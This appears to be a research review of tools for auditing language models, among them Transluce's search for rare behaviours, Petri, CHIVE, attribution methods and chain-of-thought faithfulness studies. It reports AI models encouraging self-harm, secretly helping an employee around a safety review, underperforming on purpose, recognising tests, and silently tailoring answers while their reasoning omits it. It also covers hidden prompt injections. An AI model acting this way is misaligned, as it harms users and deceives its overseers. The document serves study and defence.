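Several of these researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. In its 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, Transluce looked for odd behaviour under prompts that a real user might write. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the agents found previously unknown problems in open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, such as encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

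Rare behaviours are hard to search for because the search gets almost no feedback. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it. A prompt with a rate of one in a billion would look the same, so sampling can't show which of the two is the better starting point. Schwettmann's talk about Transluce's work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes the solution, which is to sample responses from a separate *proposal model* and use them to calculate a lower bound on how likely the target model is to produce the behaviour.

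The simplest bound of this kind shows why that helps. Let r(x) be the rate of the behaviour under prompt x, and let q be a proposal model that writes only responses showing the behaviour. Then

log r(x) ≥ the average of log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) over responses y drawn from q.

The right-hand side needs only the probability that the target model would write each response, so it can be calculated even if the target model never writes one in testing. It rises as a prompt makes the behaviour more likely, so the search can use it to guide its choice of prompts. Transluce's version, the *propensity bound*, also accounts for how fully a response meets the description.

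Transluce has since applied automated search to newer models. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 behaviour patterns, with over 175,000 transcripts, from six open models including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. In one case, a user asked how to get grime out of grout, and a model called Inkling answered and then made a sexual advance. Depending on the pattern, the behaviour appears in anywhere from about 1% of responses to nearly all of them.

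An AI judge decided whether each response showed the behaviour, and the search often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as an instance of the behaviour. To close such gaps, people labelled the transcripts the search had found, and a language model rewrote the instructions until the judge consistently agreed with the labels.

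### Audits of whole conversations

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, extends red teaming to long conversations. An *auditor* model steers the target model through a scenario by playing the user and making up the results of the target's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript for problems such as deception or *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

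Later versions have mostly tried to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with ways to counter *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Signs of a test are also a prompt feature. If they sway the model, an audit shows how it behaves when it suspects a test, which may differ from how it behaves otherwise.

Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software the model has in real use. Petri 3.0 also lets users change the auditor and the target separately, and connects to Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the release to May 2026. At the same time, Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral.

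### Why a successful prompt does not identify the cause

*WeirdChat* includes an English prompt about an overcrowded lifeboat that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian. Chowdhury and colleagues write that they don't yet know why. The prompt has labels in angle brackets around its two parts, a bulleted list in each part, a well-known type of moral dilemma, and a request to compare two ethical theories. Any of these, or a combination of them, could be responsible.

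Finding the cause requires editing the prompt and counting how often Russian appears in the answers. Useful edits would be to remove the bracketed labels, turn the bullet points into prose, or keep the layout but replace the dilemma with a question about gardening. If removing the labels stopped the Russian, a similar-sized change elsewhere in the prompt would still be needed to check whether any disturbance has the same effect. Adding the labels to other English prompts would then show whether the labels alone are enough to produce Russian. Schwettmann's talk describes early work like this at Transluce, where researchers vary the features of a successful prompt one at a time.

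The number of responses needed depends on how common the behaviour is. If it appears in 1% of responses, 100 responses to an edited prompt will contain no examples of it about 37% of the time, even if the edit did nothing. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 300 responses per edit.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* investigates why models reported wrongdoing, cheated or deliberately underperformed in a set of cases. The same action could be a serious warning or a false alarm, depending on the motive. The paper recommends reading the model's stated reasoning first.

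### From a surprising answer to an explanation

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the whole process. Their program, CHIVE (short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), doesn't need anyone to choose a behaviour beforehand. It takes prompts from any source, looks for surprising answers and runs experiments to explain them. Most of the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The program works in four steps:

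1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the prompt with all its responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. The program continues with behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
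3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of responses and has another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the fixed question for every response. The agent tries to rule out competing explanations as well as to confirm its own, then writes a report.
4. **Verify.** A judge that took no part in the investigation rates how well the experiments support the report, from 1 to 10. For the evaluation data, the program averaged five ratings and kept reports that scored at least 8.

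Screening took the most manual work. When Opus had only written criteria, it picked dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers built up a pool of 185 rated examples and showed Opus five of them at a time.

An investigation costs between $1 and $2, excluding the cost of running the target model. The more thorough ones cost about $1.90, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for verification. The researchers think one rating would probably work as well as five, which would remove most of the verification cost.

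This is far less than the $97 per finding that Arcuschin and colleagues spent, but they measured small average effects over many applications, while CHIVE explains large effects on one prompt. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard deviation of about 13 points from chance alone. CHIVE would need about 2,900 responses to each version to reliably detect an effect of 3.7 points on one prompt.

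### Why Gemma misread a random number function

One of the WildChat prompts asked for an explanation of a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min.

Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B typically went through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 responses.

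The agent suspected the names of the parameters, since "max" suggests an upper limit but the function uses it as a multiplier. It tested this explanation and several others:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
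| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

Renaming both parameters to neutral letters cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The names don't affect what the function returns, so they are a clear example of a spurious feature. The other 40-odd lines of the script made no difference to the error.

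The partial renamings show why one successful edit isn't enough to identify the cause. Replacing only "max" removed most of the errors, and so did replacing only "min". The error is common only when both names suggest limits, so someone who stopped after replacing "max" would have found only part of the cause.

The report is less convincing about the alternative explanations. It rejects the idea that Gemma noticed the problem but kept quiet to be helpful, because the model still made the mistake in 43% of responses when asked to look for bugs. But that request halved the error rate, and it may have done so by making the model check its work more carefully. That would be a second influence on the error, even if the proposed motive is wrong. Small differences in the table also mean little, since the gap between 7% and 17% is three responses out of 30.

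The fixed question also has a weakness, because a response that doesn't state a range counts as free of the error. Some of the improvement could therefore come from Gemma leaving out the range, although the drop to 1 in 30 is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Reading the 30 responses would show how often Gemma left the range out.

### Other causes that CHIVE found

Many of the causes are details that nobody would put on a list of biases. When a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing it stopped the behaviour. In another case, the user wanted a short script introduction for a tabloid headline, "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma invented a story about secret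 charity work, but didn't when the headline said "Fans" instead of "Crew".

Experiments can also show how narrow a cause is. In an example from *Sample binary causal claims*, a model changed the style of certain names when it wrote code for Django, a tool for building websites. It did this for only one type of database field, and it did not change nonsense names.

CHIVE also ran without modification on conversations from Petri, so Petri can produce the misbehaviour and CHIVE can then look for the cause. In one investigation, a model had helped an employee get around a safety review in secret. CHIVE traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

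With reasoning models, the stated reasoning sometimes pointed to the wrong cause. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its stated reason was that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### How much an explanation establishes

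Anyone can repeat the experiments' measurements, but the explanations are Opus's interpretations of them. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they don't treat them as ground truth.

The verification step is a limited safeguard because Opus 4.6 was also the verifier in these runs, and a separate copy of the same model may well overlook the same alternatives. A model from another company would be a better check.

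CHIVE also skips any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses, which would exclude the rarest and perhaps most dangerous entries in a catalogue like *WeirdChat*. It also requires a cause that an edit can change cleanly. In a story, changing almost any detail may change the main character's name from Sarah to Anna, so no single feature explains the change.

For their own evaluations, the researchers turned the experiments into *claims*, each stating that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and dropped the claims in between. The false claims are plausible because each is an idea the agent had thought worth testing.

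They then removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose edit changed several things at once, and claims that failed when another agent redid the edit from a description. About 90% passed this last test, which is good evidence that the measured effects don't usually depend on an edit's exact wording. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma. Requiring a concrete mechanism and balancing true and false claims removed most of the others.

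### Do tools that read a model's internals help?

While a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have built tools to translate these into something readable, and a natural hope is that such a tool would reveal the cause of an answer without any edits. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds:

- an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations
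- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words
- a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled concepts.

An AI agent read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once without a tool and once with up to five uses of one. The table shows the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

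| Agent making the prediction | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for a reasoning model, and with all the filters on the claims removed. Allowing more tool use didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to find better instructions and settings for each tool.

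The tools' output did affect the agents' verdicts. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones. More than four-fifths of these changes were towards predicting no effect. As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In the Twitch case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name. Gemma had actually copied the default setting. Without the autoencoder, the agent had slightly favored the right explanation because it had noticed where the name appeared.

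Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to the tools' output, which usually mentions both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never that one leads to the other. They found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 true claims. The agent therefore has to guess the connection from concepts that appear near each other, and most of those clues are already in the conversation.

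The same kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests on models with a planted bias. According to the researchers, narrow training to plant a bias leaves traces that are easy to notice, such as a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. When the behaviour arises naturally, its cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

Another defence of the tools is that they are meant to suggest ideas for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. For each of the eight combinations of model and case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and for six combinations it was there in all 10. Four cases are few,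 and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions. Still, the result suggests that a capable agent usually has ideas about the cause, and that working out which one is right is harder.

The comparison is limited in ways that favour plain reading of the conversation. Every claim concerns a behaviour that Opus had explained by editing the prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need a tool. Tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as finding out whether a model silently suspected a test. The researchers regard their result as a bad sign for those cases, but they did not test them. They also let the tools read activations but not change them, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. They don't know how high a score is possible under this restriction. Better tools might find the missing connections, or the connections might be visible only in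 the model's parameters.

### Training models to predict the effect of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's data for training. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked it a yes-or-no question about whether a certain edit would change its behaviour. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on about 37,000 and 40,000 such questions respectively. The larger model had carried out its own investigations, so it wasn't learning from a stronger model.

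Both models improved substantially on investigations kept out of the training data, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversations but had no special training. This held for both WildChat conversations and conversations from Petri, a source the training data didn't include.

A harder test used planted hints. In one version, a user asks whether the writer of a forum post behaved badly and adds their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question comes with a cue, such as a professor's supposed answer. The model is then asked whether removing the hint would change its answer. In each cell below, the first figure is how often it answered yes when the hint had changed its answer, and the second is how often it answered yes when the hint had not.

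| Target model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no. Training helped in all four tests, although none of the training data came from this setting. Earlier methods had generalised only from one kind of hint to another. Even after training, the large model missed the influence of the user's opinion in 89% of the cases where it had mattered. Its AUROC was better than this miss rate would lead one to expect, so it often ranked the cases correctly, but its threshold for answering yes was too high.

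A model trained in this way might be using knowledge of its own workings, or it might just have learned what tends to sway models like it. To find out, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, then trained both on data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. An earlier study of hints had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues don't know why their result differs.

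Predicting the effect of a proposed edit is of little practical use, since one can simply make the edit. A model that could name the cause unprompted would be more helpful, so the researchers also trained both models to write full explanations of their behaviour. On the hint tests, the large model's accuracy in saying whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, while the small model didn't improve. The researchers then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. Weak models did better with the explanations than with the conversation alone, but strong ones did worse, because the explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

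## Do attribution scores or the model's own explanation reveal the cause?

Attribution scores and a model's stated reasons are useful for finding candidate biases, but neither can replace editing the prompt to find the cause. Each edit requires a new batch of answers, while attribution scores explain a single existing answer, and the reasons that many models write out are even easier to obtain. However, attribution methods often disagree with one another, and stated reasons leave out much of what influenced the answer.

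### The main methods in one small example

Suppose a model's decision on a loan depends on three lines in the application (the numbers are invented). With none of them, the chance of approval is 40%. A line about a steady income adds 30 percentage points. A line about playing chess adds 20, and so does a line about coaching chess, but both together still add only 20. If a, b and c are 1 when the playing, coaching and income lines are present and 0 when they are absent, the chance of approval in per cent is

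f(a, b, c) = 40 + 20(a + b − ab) + 30c,

which is 90% for the full application.

*Leave-one-out* removes one part i and measures the drop:

s_i = f(everything) − f(everything except i).

Removing the income line lowers approval by 30 points. Removing only the line about playing chess changes nothing, because the line about coaching chess has the same effect, and removing only the coaching line changes nothing for the same reason. Both chess lines therefore score 0, even though mentioning chess raises approval by 20 points.

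*Shapley values* avoid this by considering every order in which one could add the parts to an empty application:

s_i = the average over all orders of f(parts before i, plus i) − f(parts before i).

The playing line comes before the coaching line in half of the orders. It adds 20 points in those orders and nothing in the others, so its average is 10. The coaching line also scores 10.

*LIME* removes random sets of parts, records the model's output each time and fits a simple formula to the results:

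f ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where z_i is 1 if part i was kept and 0 if not. The weights w_i are the scores. LIME normally gives more importance to versions close to the original, but if all eight versions of the application count equally, the weights are 10, 10 and 30.

ContextCite applies LIME's idea to the passages of a long context, according to Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) in *AttnTrace*. It can use a *Lasso* fit, which chooses the weights that minimise

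the mean squared error + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The second term pushes small weights to exactly zero, so the result is a short list. In the loan example, λ = 5 is just enough to remove both chess lines and leaves the income line with a score of 20.

Gradient methods need continuous inputs, which for text are the word embeddings x_i. The simplest score is the length of the gradient, ‖∂f/∂x_i‖, which shows how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's embedding. A variant, *gradient × input*, multiplies the gradient by the embedding. If a, b and c can take any value from 0 to 1, the gradient for the playing line is 20(1 − b). This is zero in the full application, where b = 1, so the method misses chess for the same reason as leave-one-out.

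*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline x′, such as an empty text, to the real input:

s_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

On the path from an empty application, a, b and c all equal α, so each chess line scores ∫₀¹ 20(1 − α) dα = 10. The three scores add up to 50, the difference between 90% and 40%, as the property called *completeness* requires.

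| Method | Plays chess | Coaches chess | Steady income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley values | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| LIME, equal weighting | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Lasso with λ = 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An auditor who used only leave-one-out would conclude that chess doesn't matter.

Deleting text also leaves a gap, and the model may react to the gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the real token with all the tokens that could have stood in its place. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of token i is

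A_i = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown)],

where the lower probability is an average over every possible token, weighted by how likely each one is in that position. This is closer to a counterfactual pair than a deletion is, but it varies only one token at a time.

### Cost and access

A gradient takes about one run of the model, and integrated gradients takes one for each step along the path, often 100 or more. Leave-one-out takes one run for each part of the prompt. Exact Shapley values take one run for every combination of parts. A document of 11,200 words, cut into 100-word passages, has 112 parts and about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so programs estimate the values from a sample.

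Gradient methods need the model's weights. Other methods need only the probability that the model gives the same answer to an altered prompt, but providers of commercial models often don't reveal it. In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) could not run three attribution methods on GPT-4o for this reason. Estimating the probability from repeated answers would multiply the number of queries. Wang and colleagues suggest computing the scores on an open model instead, but that model may be sensitive to different features of the prompt.

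### From scores to misleading phrases

Attribution can be a good source of ideas. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to Neural Programmer, a model that answers questions about tables by turning each question into a short series of operations, such as choosing the first row or the smallest value. Words like "in", "at" and "the" influenced the choice of operations more than nouns and adjectives did.

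The researchers noted which irrelevant words triggered which operations, then used those words to write four harmless-looking phrases by hand. For example, "not" triggered three operations, so one phrase was "in not a lot of words". The model's accuracy was 33.5% on the original questions and between 10.0% and 23.5% when one of the phrases was added at the start or end. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each phrase, accuracy was 3.3%.

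Any added phrase might lower accuracy, so the researchers also tried "please answer" and "do you know", whose words had low scores. Accuracy was 27.1% with these two phrases combined, compared with 5.6% for two of the misleading phrases combined, which is the fairest comparison.

They also studied a model that answers questions about photographs. Asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, it correctly answered "very", and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. When the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. Much of that accuracy did not depend on the word, since the model kept 44% of its original accuracy with no question at all.

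In both cases, attribution pointed to a possible cause, and an edit then provided evidence for it. These were small networks built for one task, but the procedure would work the same way on a newer model with open weights.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

To test whether the scores point to the right words, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) made such models in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding 20% more examples to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The added examples contained made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined it. In the others, the token counted only if a second one was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

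Models trained on this mixture correctly labelled nearly 100% of new examples containing the shortcut. Models trained on the original data got 50% right, no better than guessing. The first group must therefore have relied on the made-up tokens, so a good attribution method should rank those tokens at the top.

The table shows precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. Only the top one or two tokens count, depending on the shortcut's size. Each range covers the three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. The LSTM is an older type of network than BERT.

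| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, masked or unknown word as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered versions | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A word's gradient is a vector (a list of numbers), and the methods differ only in whether they take the vector's length or the average of its numbers, in which positive and negative values cancel out. Only the length works on BERT, and it works far less well on the LSTM, where precision was mostly about 0.5 for two-token shortcuts, as if it had found one token and missed the other. Integrated gradients depended heavily on its settings, and its precision on BERT was as low as 0.10 with a different baseline and output.

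Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. Without a planted shortcut, researchers have no obvious way to tell which method to trust. In one real film review, the name "Eastwood" had the highest score of any word by gradient length, the lowest by both LIME and gradient × input, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A researcher who suspected that famous names sway the model could not confirm or rule that out from these scores.

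These shortcuts were also all individual tokens, which suits methods that highlight words. A feature like formal tone is spread over the whole text, so a person would still have to guess what the highlighted words have in common, even if the scores were perfect.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Bastings and colleagues could check the rankings because they had chosen the tokens themselves, but an auditor usually doesn't know which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the problem of unknown shortcuts in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using image classifiers for X-rays and dog breeds. They planted a shortcut in the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background.

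The attribution methods produced heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its score. The researchers compared them using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map marking only the tag. But heatmaps from models that did not rely on it also reached 0.46 to 0.61, so they could have led someone to suspect a sound model. No method reliably showed when a model relied on blur.

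In a second experiment, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts beforehand. The table gives the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

| What people saw | Not told | Told |
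|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (a gradient method called SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less confident in the faulty classifiers, but people rejected one only when they had both a warning and a method that tests a concept the user must name first.

Heatmaps could still contain information that people can't see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, 2022) tested this by replacing the human reader with a program. For each kind of planted mark, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the program to tell the two groups apart using heatmaps from 70 classifiers in each group, and tested it on the other 30 in each.

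Guessing would be right half of the time. With integrated gradients, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% on another. On the second set, it did as well on unmarked images from classes that the shortcut didn't involve, where a person would see nothing unusual.

This answers only part of the objection. The program can detect a faulty classifier it wasn't trained on, but whoever trains it needs many classifiers with the same shortcut, and so must already know what the shortcut is. Training 200 copies of a large language model would also be far too expensive.

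### Locating inserted text

Recent work on language models has often used attribution more narrowly, to find text that an attacker has hidden in a long document. Wang and colleagues took documents from three datasets, with average lengths of 10,600 to 18,400 words, and inserted at five places an instruction to give a certain wrong answer. They cut each document into 100-word passages, and each method picked the five most likely to have caused the answer from the target model, Llama 3.1 8B.

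| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.21–0.25 | 2–3 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| LIME / ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 |

Leave-one-out fails here for the same reason as in the chess example. The document contains five copies of the instruction, so removing one changes almost nothing. Giving the model one passage at a time works very well because each copy is enough to produce the answer by itself. However, it would miss two passages that produce the answer only together.

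AttnTrace uses *attention weights*, the numbers that set how much each earlier token feeds into the one the model is processing. A passage's score is the average of its five highest weights. Attention spreads out when several passages lead the model towards the same answer, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

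Jia and colleagues found attribution less effective. In their main tests, the text picked out by three attribution methods overlapped with the inserted text by 0.21 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own program, PromptLocate, reached 0.94 to 0.98. It uses a detector trained to recognise inserted instructions, rather than attribution, to find suspicious segments, and then looks for nearby text that doesn't fit the rest.

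The comparison is a little unfair to attribution, because the model sometimes ignored the inserted task. In those cases the inserted text may not have caused the answer, so a low score could be correct. The comparison still shows that a specialised detector can beat a general method when the kind of feature is known in advance. An inserted command is also unusually easy to detect, because it has a strong effect and sits in one place. High precision on it doesn't show that the same method would find an influence such as an applicant's fluency in English.

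### What a score explains

A classifier gives one output, but a language model writes one token after another, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a score has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things:

- the quantity to explain, such as a probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed during the calculation
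- which part of the output to explain
- how the model generates its output
- which parts of the input can receive a score.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive a score, much of the score for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If only the prompt can receive a score, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows which part of the prompt led to "noir". Nguyen's term for confusing the two is the *self-attribution fallacy*.

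On 120 factual questions, integrated gradients gave 29% of the total score to the model's own earlier tokens and 25% to the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the model's own tokens fixed, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Explaining the log probability instead of the probability changed the ranking even more, although both describe the same prediction.

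The scores also failed to satisfy completeness, which requires them to sum to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. With 200 steps, the sum missed the actual change by a median of 47%. The model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and its choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the real input. Holding that choice fixed reduced the error to 17%. The rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in order of their score beat deleting them in random order for 91% of the outputs tested.

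Better calculations alone won't solve the problem. Nguyen discusses a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that proves methods with completeness and linearity may do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. Integrated gradients normally has both properties. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they happen on every model, so a high score still has to be tested by editing the prompt.

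The self-attribution fallacy is an even greater danger with reasoning models. If a model writes that an applicant's risk is too high and then rejects the loan, much of the attribution score for the rejection may go to that sentence, which doesn't show why the model judged the risk too high.

### Does the stated reasoning admit the influence?

A model's written reasoning could directly reveal what caused its answer, if the reasoning were complete. Researchers usually test this by planting a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue when the answer changes. They normally put the cue in the user's message. Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023, and several groups have used it since.

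*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each of the 5,000 test prompts also contained a cue to the user's preference, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as when an agent looks up the user's emails. In both places, the cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it.

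A model can mention a preference without admitting that it acted on it. The researchers therefore counted whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

U = F(1 − V).

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those say so, U is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

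Across all models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the cue arrived. Every model's reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap in V ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although OLMo seldom followed cues from tools. The gap in U was between 3 and 21 points. All 15 models also made fewer admissions with raw material than with a plain summary. Whether a feature counts as an unstated influence can therefore depend on where the model read about it.

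Reasoning that doesn't mention the cue may sometimes be accurate, because an answer can match the user's preference by coincidence, as with the random flips in the loan decisions. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they can't have removed it entirely. If cues from tools sway fewer answers, a larger share of the matches will be coincidences, and even accurate reasoning would mention following the cue less often. Every scenario has a version for each of two opposing preferences, so comparing the two sets of answers would show how many the cue had changed.

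Reading the reasoning also barely helped a second model detect the tailoring, because most of the evidence was in the answer. GPT-5.6-Luna scored transcripts from the largest model in each of the eight families. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73 when it saw both the reasoning and the answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Leaving out the reasoning lowered this by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and by no detectable amount for cues from tools.

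Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in U between the two positions on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either. More reasoning reduced silent adoption in the two GPT-OSS models but made little difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

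Training may do more, as it did when Karvonen and colleagues taught models to predict the effects of edits. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to write reasoning that better indicates how they would answer a changed question. The gain was 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on general questions. An audit for features that nobody has listed is more like the general questions, because there is no known hint for the reasoning to mention.

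## When is a measured influence real, and when is it wrong?

When an answer changes after an edit, the cause may be chance, the scoring program, or a side effect of the edit rather than the feature the researchers meant to change. Better controls can rule out most of these explanations, but they can't show that a real influence is a mistake, because some tasks call for different answers to different people.

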